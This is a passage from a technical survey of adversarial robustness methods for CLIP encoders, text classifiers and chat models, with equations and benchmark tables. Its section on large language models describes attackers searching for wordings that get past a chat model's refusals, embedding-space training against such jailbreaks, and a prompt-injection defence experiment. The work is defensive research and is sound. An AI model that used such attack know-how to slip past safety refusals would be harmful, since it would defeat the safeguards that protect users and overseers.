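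TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's clear advantage is in clean accuracy, which is about seven points higher overall at both training radii. On Stanford Cars, for example, the original CLIP scored 77.9%, FARE trained at 4/255 scored 63.8% and TeCoA scored 37.9%. But preserving CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs doesn't preserve its accuracy on every dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA.

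FARE's half-point lead in the last column is an artefact of PCAM, one of the 13 datasets. PCAM is a yes-or-no classification task on medical images, so an encoder that gives the same answer every time scores about 50%. FARE scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, while TeCoA fell to 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, both average 30.9 to 31.0% at 4/255.

FARE's robustness also fades faster than TeCoA's beyond the training radius. When both are trained at 2/255, they are equally robust at 2/255, but TeCoA is 6.5 points ahead at 4/255. A smaller CLIP encoder trained at 1/255 showed the same pattern. Both methods had 38% robust accuracy at 1/255, but at 4/255 TeCoA had 9.6% and FARE had 2.9%. This may be because TeCoA's cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, which pushes image embeddings away from the class boundaries, while FARE's loss only keeps them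 close to CLIP's original embeddings.

### LORE: a limit on the clean embedding

*LORE* starts from the weakness that encoders A and B illustrate. The early instability described above is worst at large training radii, such as 8/255 or 10/255, where clean accuracy under FARE dropped sharply and the encoder permanently lost some of what it had learned.

An obvious remedy is to add a penalty, $\lambda\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. This helped less than hoped, because each gain in robustness still cost a lot of clean accuracy. LORE sets a limit instead. It minimises the FARE loss subject to

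$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

for almost every clean image. With $\rho=0.1$ and an original embedding of length 10, the squared distance may be at most 10, which is a distance of about 3.2.

Training enforces the limit through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself to how badly the encoder breaks the constraint:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\,\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2+\lambda(x)\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big].$$

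If the squared distance in the example is 14, the bracket after $\lambda(x)$ equals 4, so training raises the multiplier and gives fidelity more weight in the next update. If the squared distance is 6, the bracket equals −4 and the multiplier falls. A small two-layer network computes $\lambda(x)$ from the reference embedding, so the weight can vary by image. A single shared multiplier would enforce the limit only on average, and in a direct comparison it gave similar clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy.

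The limit implies that an image embedding's cosine with any text embedding changes by at most $2\sqrt\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$ that is 0.63, which is too loose to be useful. The exact geometric maximum is about 0.32, still ten times the gap between "dog" and "cat" in the example. The constraint may well help, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

*LORE* compares the two methods on ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder, using the same 13 datasets and the same two PGD attacks as before. Each row uses one radius for both training and testing:

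| Radius | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |

The gains in clean accuracy grow with the radius, as the account of early instability predicts. The average robust accuracies in the last two rows overstate robustness, because PCAM's 50% alone contributes almost four points to each.

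LORE makes five weight updates per batch and FARE makes one, which seriously weakens the comparison. The batches were also much larger than those of Schlarmann and colleagues, with 448 images on each of up to eight processors instead of 128 in total. If all eight processors were used for one run, FARE would have made only about a thousand updates in three epochs, compared with 20,000 in the original two-epoch recipe.

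Schlarmann and colleagues' own results for FARE on this encoder suggest that the difference matters:

| Radius | FARE, original recipe, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, original recipe, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 38.0% | 38.7% |
| 4/255 | 48.6% | 50.2% | 21.9% | 22.5% |

Most of LORE's advantage at the smaller radii disappears against this stronger baseline. There is no such comparison at 8/255 or 10/255, where the constraint has the most to correct and LORE's gains were largest.

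A constraint only removes encoders from consideration, so in principle it can't lower the best achievable FARE loss. Any gain in robustness must come from training that finds a better solution among the encoders that remain. The timings partly support this. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, LORE reached 30% robust accuracy at 2/255 after 185 minutes, which FARE never reached. But with a convolutional CLIP encoder on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, LORE took 63 minutes to reach 35%, while FARE took 40 minutes.

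Both methods also work on image encoders that have no paired text encoder. *LORE* tested DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, on ImageNet with a fixed classification head. For the smaller DINOv2 model trained at 4/255, LORE raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3% and left robust accuracy at that radius almost unchanged (30.3% against 30.7%). At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 55.1% to 75.1% and robust accuracy from 8.1% to 13.7%.

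### CARE: merging two encoders

In July 2026, two groups combined TeCoA, which does better on classes it has trained on, with FARE, which does better on everything else. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train one encoder with each loss and merge the weights, a method they call CARE.

Both encoders start from CLIP. At each training step, five attack steps produce a shared perturbation, and each encoder then refines it with five more steps on its own loss. Two extra terms keep the encoders from drifting apart. The FARE encoder learns to match the TeCoA encoder's class scores on clean images, and the TeCoA encoder learns to match the FARE encoder's clean embeddings. A third set of weights follows the midpoint of the two:

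$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;0.999\,\theta+0.001\left(\tfrac12\theta_{\text{TeCoA}}+\tfrac12\theta_{\text{FARE}}\right).$$

Only this third encoder remains after training, so using it costs no more than using CLIP. All encoders below trained at 4/255, and robust accuracy is at the same radius:

| Encoder size and test | TeCoA | FARE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet, clean | 75.2% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
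| ViT-L/14, ImageNet, robust | 44.3% | 33.3% | 47.1% |
| ViT-L/14, 13 others, clean | 54.2% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| ViT-L/14, 13 others, robust | 31.9% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet, clean | 57.8% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet, robust | 28.6% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| ViT-B/32, 13 others, clean | 40.7% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| ViT-B/32, 13 others, robust | 23.0% | 23.5% | 25.6% |

On the larger encoder, CARE outperforms the two methods it builds on in every measure. The comparison on the smaller encoder is fairer because Nguyen and colleagues retrained all three methods there with the same settings. CARE still has the best clean accuracy and the best robustness on other datasets, but it is 3.2 points behind TeCoA in robustness on ImageNet.

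For ViT-L/14, the TeCoA and FARE scores are identical to those Schlarmann and colleagues published. The TeCoA and FARE encoders used a learning rate of 0.00001, and CARE used one five times higher. In Schlarmann and colleagues' trials with FARE on ViT-B/32, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 14.8% to 20.2%. Some of CARE's gain on ImageNet probably comes from its higher learning rate.

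Weight averaging may account for another part of CARE's improvement. At the end of training, CARE's TeCoA encoder had 28.4% robust accuracy on the 13 other datasets and its FARE encoder had 33.3%, while the merged weights reached 34.5%. The published comparisons don't include a FARE encoder with a moving average of its own weights, which would show how much the second encoder adds.

The results in LLaVA are mixed. Over the same four datasets, CARE trained at 4/255 averages 64.6 on clean images and 27.4 under attack at 4/255, compared with 65.0 and 26.3 for FARE. It answers questions better under attack but worse on clean images. Training CARE took 83 hours and 52.6 GB of memory, compared with about 50 hours and 25.0 GB for FARE. That is a lot of extra time and memory for a one-point gain in LLaVA, though it is easier to justify for someone who also wants good zero-shot classification.

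### Dual adversarial fine-tuning

The second method trains a single encoder on two targets at once. It comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, some of whom had earlier developed PMG-AFT. Their method, DAFT, adds a caption term to half of FARE's loss:

$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t^+))+0.2,\;0\big)+0.5\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

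Here $t^+$ is the image's own caption and $t^-$ is the other caption in the batch most similar to the perturbed image. If the perturbed image has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with $t^+$ and 0.20 with $t^-$, the first term is $0.20-0.24+0.2=0.16$. This term reaches zero only when the similarity with $t^+$ is at least 0.2 higher than with $t^-$. The attack raises the whole sum and the weight update lowers it.

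Wang and colleagues trained every method at 4/255 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They then removed parts of DAFT's loss and tested at 2/255:

| Loss | Zero-shot classification | Captioning score | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding term only (FARE) | 37.7% | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Caption term only | 33.7% | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| Both (DAFT) | 38.9% | 41.5 | 30.1% |

Most of the robustness comes from the embedding term, and captions add one or two points. At 4/255, DAFT's gains over FARE were about the same size, at 1.4 points for classification, 2.1 for captioning and 0.9 for question answering. On clean images, DAFT scored slightly lower than FARE on all three tasks. This fits the results for AdvFLYP, where the embedding terms mainly protected clean accuracy.

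Two of the supporting experiments are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the embedding term works much worse with class labels than with captions, but their three scores for the label version are identical to PMG-AFT's scores elsewhere in their results, so the experiment may not have tested labels combined with FARE's loss. They also found almost no robustness (0.2% in classification) when $t^-$ was the least similar caption instead of the most similar. Such an easy caption makes the first term useless, but the embedding term should still have made the encoder about as robust as FARE.

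The choice of training images mattered far more than the captions did. Wang and colleagues' 11 classification datasets are all among the 13 that Schlarmann and colleagues used, and the original CLIP's clean averages on them agree to within half a point. With the same encoder, training radius and type of attack, the results at 4/255 were:

| Method | Training images | Clean, 11 datasets | Robust, 11 datasets |
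|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | COCO | 58.3% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | COCO | 57.4% | 23.0% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 62.6% | 31.0% |

COCO has roughly a tenth as many images as ImageNet, and its photographs usually show several objects at once. FARE can use ImageNet without captions, whereas DAFT would need a person or a captioning model to write them first. Until DAFT is trained on a larger dataset, plain FARE on ImageNet is the better choice for zero-shot classification.

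COCO also understates TeCoA's performance, because TeCoA's loss assumes one correct class per image. DAFT's 12-point lead over TeCoA at 2/255 therefore doesn't reliably indicate how the two would compare on ImageNet.

### Adversarial training from the beginning

All these methods add robustness to an encoder that was first trained without attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained CLIP adversarially from random weights on web-scale data and called the result ΔCLIP. They then built Δ²LLaVA, a version of LLaVA that uses ΔCLIP, and applied adversarial training again while teaching it to follow instructions about images.

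The gains are much larger than those of LORE, CARE or DAFT over FARE. ΔCLIP's robustness on ImageNet exceeded that of the previous best models by about 20%. Δ²LLaVA improved robustness by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering. The new models were also better than the fine-tuned ones at zero-shot recognition, so the extra robustness didn't reduce clean performance.

ΔCLIP shows that adversarial training from scratch is possible, but it takes a lot of computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in their work on DAFT, call it impractical because of the computation and data it needs. By the earlier count, a training step with two attack steps takes 7 units of computation instead of 3. A run on as many images as CLIP's original training would therefore take about 2.3 times as much computation as that training, and more than a thousand times as much as FARE. Using fewer images or a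 lower resolution would reduce the computation, but would be unlikely to bring it down to FARE's level.

The gains could also have several sources. ΔCLIP was trained on far more perturbed images than FARE, along with their captions, and it had no fragile features to unlearn. Δ²LLaVA's language model was also trained against attacks, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues left theirs unchanged. Fine-tuning ordinary CLIP weights with FARE on the same web images, with the same total computation, would show whether the advantage comes from starting from scratch or from scale.

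Training an encoder from random weights is expensive, and it creates another problem for an organisation that already runs systems on CLIP. The new encoder has a different embedding, which existing language models and classification heads can't use, so each of those systems would need retraining. FARE gives up some robustness to avoid that. A new system doesn't depend on the old embedding, and a single expensive training run may be worthwhile because many users can share a published encoder.

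## Text encoders and perturbed word embeddings

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a word, since replacing "good" with "great" or "bad" swaps in a different word. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest way to represent a token numerically is a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Any two tokens are then exactly $\sqrt2$ apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. A ball around one token therefore contains no other token if its radius is below $\sqrt2$, and the whole vocabulary if its radius is above $\sqrt2$, whatever the words mean.

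Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings instead. A word embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before it does anything else, whereas the embeddings in earlier sections are an encoder's output. Word embeddings can change by tiny amounts. If $s$ holds all the word embeddings of a text, a single gradient gives the perturbation

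$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y),$$

and training minimises the loss at $s$ plus the loss at $s+\delta$. A model could make this perturbation harmless by learning very long word embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled them to a fixed mean and variance.

A perturbed embedding normally matches no word, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce it. The method was therefore proposed as a way to improve accuracy, not as a defence.

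Enlarging the perturbation ball around a word's embedding would not make it a set of synonyms. In a model trained without adversarial training, the nearest words to "good" by cosine distance were, in order, "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent". A region wide enough to include "excellent" would therefore also include "bad", and substituting "bad" for "good" can reverse the correct label of a film review. Adversarial training moved "bad" from third place to nineteenth.

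Searching for a harmful direction clearly helped more than random noise did on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The error rate was 7.39% with ordinary training, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with adversarial perturbations. A version with a label-free penalty, like the one in TRADES, also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews and reached 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random noise on the same data.

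### FreeLB and SMART

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied multi-step attacks to BERT and its successor RoBERTa during fine-tuning. PGD training updates the weights using only the final perturbation. FreeLB computes the weight gradient at every perturbation along the way and uses the average:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s+\delta_t,y).$$

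Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta_0$ is random, and each later $\delta_t$ is one PGD step from the previous one. By the earlier count of computation, FreeLB with $K=3$ and PGD-3 both take 9 units per training step, three times as much as ordinary training. FreeLB's perturbations are weaker on average than PGD-3's, since one is random and the others result from only one or two steps.

RoBERTa's fine-tuning also uses dropout, which randomly switches off units. If different units were off at each attack step, each step would attack a slightly different network, so FreeLB keeps the same units off for every step of an attack. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1% on RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another.

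FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. With the same number and size of steps, FreeLB consistently beat PGD.

SMART, from Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keeps the ordinary loss on clean text and adds the worst change in the model's output as a penalty, much like TRADES:

$$L(\theta,s,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p_\theta(s+\delta),\,p_\theta(s)\big).$$

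$\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. The search takes a single step, and the radius is only 0.00001.

A second penalty, $\mu\,\mathrm{KL}_S(p_\theta(s),p_{\bar\theta}(s))$, keeps each update small by comparing the model's outputs with those from $\bar\theta$, a moving average of its past weights. Training took one weight step at a time, so comparing with the latest weights alone would have no effect. The two outputs would be identical at the start of each step, and the penalty's gradient would be zero.

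Jiang and colleagues removed each term in turn from a fine-tuned BERT. MNLI resembles RTE but has about 393,000 training examples instead of 2,500.

| Training | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the worst-case penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| SMART without the limit on updates | 85.4% | 71.2% |

The worst-case penalty accounts for most of SMART's gain on MNLI, but little of its gain on RTE. SMART gained 7.7 points on RTE, and 7.3 of them remained when the model was trained without adversarial perturbations.

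### Random noise instead of a maximum

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) dropped the search. Their method, R3F, replaces SMART's worst perturbation with random noise $z$:

$$L(\theta,s,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p_\theta(s),\,p_\theta(s+z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)\ \text{or}\ \mathcal U(-\sigma,\sigma),$$

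with $\sigma=0.00001$. They estimate the computation as equal to 4 forward passes, compared with 6 for one-step SMART and 3 for ordinary training. The estimate for R3F is probably low, because the gradient has to travel back through both the clean and the noisy copy.

These are the reported figures for RoBERTa on four GLUE tasks. In CoLA, the model classifies sentences as grammatical or not, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

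| Fine-tuning | MNLI | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 92.2% | 68.0 | 96.4% |
| Ordinary, longer and with a corrected optimiser | – | 92.2% | 69.4 | 96.9% |
| FreeLB | 90.6% | 92.6% | 71.1 | 96.7% |
| SMART | 91.1% | 92.4% | 70.6 | 96.9% |
| R3F | 91.1% | 92.4% | 71.2 | 97.0% |

R3F matches the adversarial methods, but the comparison favors it because its scores are the best of ten runs, while Zhu and colleagues reported the median of five runs for FreeLB. The highest CoLA median from Aghajanyan and colleagues' own runs was 70.6, slightly below FreeLB's 71.1.

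They also tested whether fine-tuning damages what the encoder learned in pre-training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the sentiment task SST-2, then froze it and trained a linear layer for each of six other tasks. The encoders fine-tuned with random noise gave better results than those fine-tuned with SMART or in the ordinary way.

Solving the inner maximization exactly seems unnecessary for accuracy on clean text. FreeLB supports this because it outperforms PGD while training on weaker perturbations. Miyato and colleagues' results seem to contradict it, but their perturbations were far larger, with a total length of about 5 on the rescaled embeddings.

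R3F's noise may be too small to matter. For small perturbations, the divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and noisy inputs grows with the square of the perturbation's size. If noise of 0.1 produced a divergence of 0.1, noise of 0.00001 would produce about a billionth, which is too small a penalty to have much effect on training. Dropout is a more likely source of the benefit. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1, and if different units were dropped in the clean and noisy passes, the penalty mostly measured that difference. SMART's perturbations may also be too small to matter, since its radius is tiny. Running both methods with the perturbation set to zero would show whether it contributes to the benefit.

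### Resistance to word substitutions

Better scores on clean text are weak evidence of how well a model withstands an attacker who changes words. Zhu and colleagues explicitly set security aside. They describe their attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, but that holds only if the perturbation ball is large enough to contain the replacement words' embeddings. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on ANLI, a set of difficult sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. But the pairs are fixed, and nobody chose them to exploit the SMART model's weaknesses.

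Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked their finished models. The attacks could replace any word with a similar one from a fixed list, which allows about $6^{108}$ versions of an average IMDB review. No attack can try them all, so they used two search algorithms, Genetic and PWWS.

Their baseline for adversarial fine-tuning replaces the epsilon ball with the set of all weighted averages of the embeddings of the original word and its permitted substitutes. At each position, the training attack may choose any point in this set, such as 60% "good", 30% "great" and 10% "decent". The set includes every permitted substitution, and the attack can search it using gradients because the weights vary continuously. The loss has the same form as the TRADES loss.

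| IMDB model | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| BERT, adversarial | 74.6% or 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| BERT, RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 94.9% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 80.1% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, RIFT | 84.2% | 73.5% | 66.3% |

Adversarial fine-tuning made the models far more resistant to substitutions but lowered clean accuracy by roughly 15 points, whereas FreeLB and SMART raise clean accuracy. A user who wants resistance to substitutions could easily choose a method that improves only clean accuracy, or vice versa.

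Dong and colleagues attribute part of the drop to forgetting. The fine-tuned weights moved steadily away from the pre-trained ones, and moved further when the training loss put more weight on robustness. Penalising that distance had inconsistent effects, changing robust accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points across two datasets and two models. The size of a change to the weights does not reliably indicate how much the output will change.

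Their method, RIFT, preserves information in the encoder's output instead. Let $S$ be the embedding from the encoder in training, $T$ the embedding from the reference encoder and $Y$ the label. RIFT tries to maximise

$$I(S;Y)+I(S;T\mid Y).$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much information one quantity provides about another. The first term makes the embedding useful for predicting the label, and the second makes it carry the information that the reference encoder captured about the text beyond its label.

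Mutual information is hard to compute, so for the second term they minimise a contrastive loss over $N$ texts of the same class:

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{e^{c(\hat s_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{c(\hat s_i,t_j)}}.$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the new embedding of perturbed text $i$, $t_i$ is the reference embedding of the clean text, and $c$ is a trainable measure of similarity. The loss is low when each perturbed text is easy to match to its own original. FARE's loss requires the new embedding to equal the old one, but RIFT lets the encoder rearrange its embeddings for the task, as long as the texts stay distinguishable.

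Restricting the comparison to one class keeps the two aims from conflicting. Otherwise the loss would push texts of the same class apart as strongly as texts of different classes. Removing the restriction lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack from 77.2% to 76.1%.

RIFT added 1.8 to 3.2 points of robust accuracy on IMDB. Its effect on BERT's clean accuracy is unclear, because Dong and colleagues give the baseline as 74.6% in one place and 78.1% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, since accuracy under attack was 74.8% and an attack shouldn't raise accuracy. If it is correct, RIFT improved clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Even with RIFT, clean accuracy was 11 to 15 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, so either forgetting explains only a small part of the loss or RIFT prevents only a small part of the forgetting. *ROSE* (2022) instead blocks weight updates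 that look unreliable.

### A robust text encoder for CLIP

FARE makes CLIP's image encoder robust but leaves its text encoder as fragile as before. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted the FARE loss to text with a method called LEAF. They measure a perturbation by its edit distance, $d$, the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace. With $\psi$ for the text encoder and $\psi_0$ for its reference encoder, the objective is

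$$\min_\psi\sum_i\;\max_{d(t_i,t_i')\le k}\big\|\psi(t_i')-\psi_0(t_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

Everything in this set is real text, so the search can't follow gradients. Instead, it tries a fixed number of positions, picks the most harmful one, and then tries a fixed number of characters there. In a test on a smaller CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds per batch, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search, and robust accuracy was almost the same (59.8% versus 60.2%).

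One typo can change a caption's meaning, for instance by turning "cat" into "car". Training the encoder to give both captions the same embedding would damage the encoder, so LEAF forbids edits that create a new English word. Without that rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

The main results for ViT-L/14 come from pairing the new text encoder with FARE's image encoder. AG-News is a dataset for classifying news stories by topic.

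| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Random edits during training raised robust accuracy on AG-News by 9.9 points, and searching for the worst of 50 candidates at each stage raised it by 18.7. So about half of the protection against typos came from the search, although noise may be enough to improve clean accuracy.

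The new text encoder also works in systems built on the old one. With two characters changed in each query, the share of searches that put the right photograph first rose from 30.7% to 40.2% when both encoders were robust. Image generators that use CLIP's text encoder followed misspelt captions more closely with the new encoder, without being retrained. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attack that changes the image and the text together. They also left out word substitutions, because these often change the meaning.

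### Large language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get past the refusal. Adversarial training on such wordings is expensive because finding each one takes thousands of passes through the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the word embeddings of harmful requests instead. Their method, CAT, gives each token its own $\ell_2$ ball and searches for the perturbation that makes a harmful reply $\hat y$ most likely:

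$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for each token}}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid s+\delta).$$

The weight update makes a safe reply $y$ more likely and the harmful one less likely, and adds an ordinary loss on everyday conversations $(s',y')$ to keep the model useful:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid s+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid s+\delta^*)\big]+\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid s')\big].$$

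This isn't strictly a min-max problem, because the attack raises only one of the terms that the update lowers. A second method, CAPO, doesn't need everyday conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself that receives the unperturbed request. In a related set-up, training became unstable when the copy received the perturbed request.

Each attack took 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold reduction in total computation.

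They then attacked five models, with 2 to 7 billion weights, using real text. Robustness to perturbed embeddings largely carried over to these attacks. On Zephyr, an attack that automatically rewords requests succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. None of the main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, but the test had only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%. The rewording attack still worked often on two of the models trained with CAT.

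Two controls suggest that the perturbations cause the improvement. Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO but no attack gave no robustness, and a single attack step gave about as much robustness as ten. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their $p$-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points.

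The trained models also learned some of the wording of the training data. R2D2's model refused to tell a story when the request was a blunt command, phrased like the harmful examples, but agreed when asked politely. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused fewer harmless requests, though they too reacted to phrasing as well as content.

It is not obvious why this works. The radius was 5 to 10% of the average length of a word embedding, so the balls presumably contain few other tokens' embeddings, and many text attacks add new words rather than alter existing ones. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer the first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters some of those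 examples. Training with a larger radius in embedding space lowers the limit.

The theorem is only a partial explanation, because the inputs in its model are continuous numbers, not words. The limit also depends on how strongly the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore added to CAT a penalty on uneven stretching, which gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models and six attacks.

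Other researchers combine text attacks with embedding attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, as more effective than training with embedding attacks alone, with a similar running time.

*SecPO* (2026) tested embedding attacks as a way to train models against prompt injection, where text that a model is processing contains instructions it should ignore, and found no benefit. The experiment inserted ten trainable word embeddings into each training example, varying their position and the number of attack steps across six configurations. Prompt injections succeeded against the resulting models 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed examples of real text. That baseline left little room for improvement. The experiment also covered only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,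 and inserted new vectors, whereas CAT makes small changes to existing ones.

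## How far the robustness carries over to other attacks and tasks

A robust accuracy figure applies to one set of weights under one attack. A real attacker may use a stronger search than the one in the test, or make large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes across the whole image. Someone who reuses the encoder may also train it further on clean images, which can remove the robustness entirely.

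### Gradient masking

Some defences raise robust accuracy only by spoiling the gradient that the attack follows. The harmful perturbations still exist, but PGD can no longer find them. This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- The gradient is missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero.
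- The gradient is random. If the network adds noise to its calculations, each gradient points in a somewhat different direction.
- The gradient vanishes or explodes because the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

An attacker can get around all three. Against rounding, the attacker runs the image forward through the real defence but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, which works because a rounded image is almost the same as the original. Against noise, the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. Against a long chain, the attacker searches only among images that the chain leaves unchanged, so the gradient can skip the chain.

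Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed no sign of gradient masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255.

Masking can also happen by accident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 changes none of its predictions. But if the correct class led the only other class by 2 points, it now leads by 200, and the wrong class's probability drops from 0.12 to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes with it. Croce and Hein therefore designed the second loss in AutoAttack so that scaling has no effect on it:

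$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With the first class correct, scores of (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) both give −0.5. One CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients vanished in this way had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack.

The choice of loss generally mattered more than the details of the search. Across 43 models, a better rule for choosing the step size lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

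### Checks for a weak attack

An attack can also fail because it stops too soon. Suppose a PGD run from a random start has a 30% chance of finding a harmful perturbation for each image. A single run would give a robust accuracy of 70%, but ten independent runs per image would give $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Adding steps helps less reliably than adding runs. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps, so an attack with many steps can still be weak.

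Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

| Suspicious result | Why it suggests a failed search |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more harm than a multi-step attack | Several small steps should find at least as much harm as one large step |
| A black-box attack does more harm than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
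| Some images survive an attack of unlimited size | An unlimited attacker can turn any image into one from another class |
| Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |
| A much larger radius hardly lowers accuracy | The larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one |

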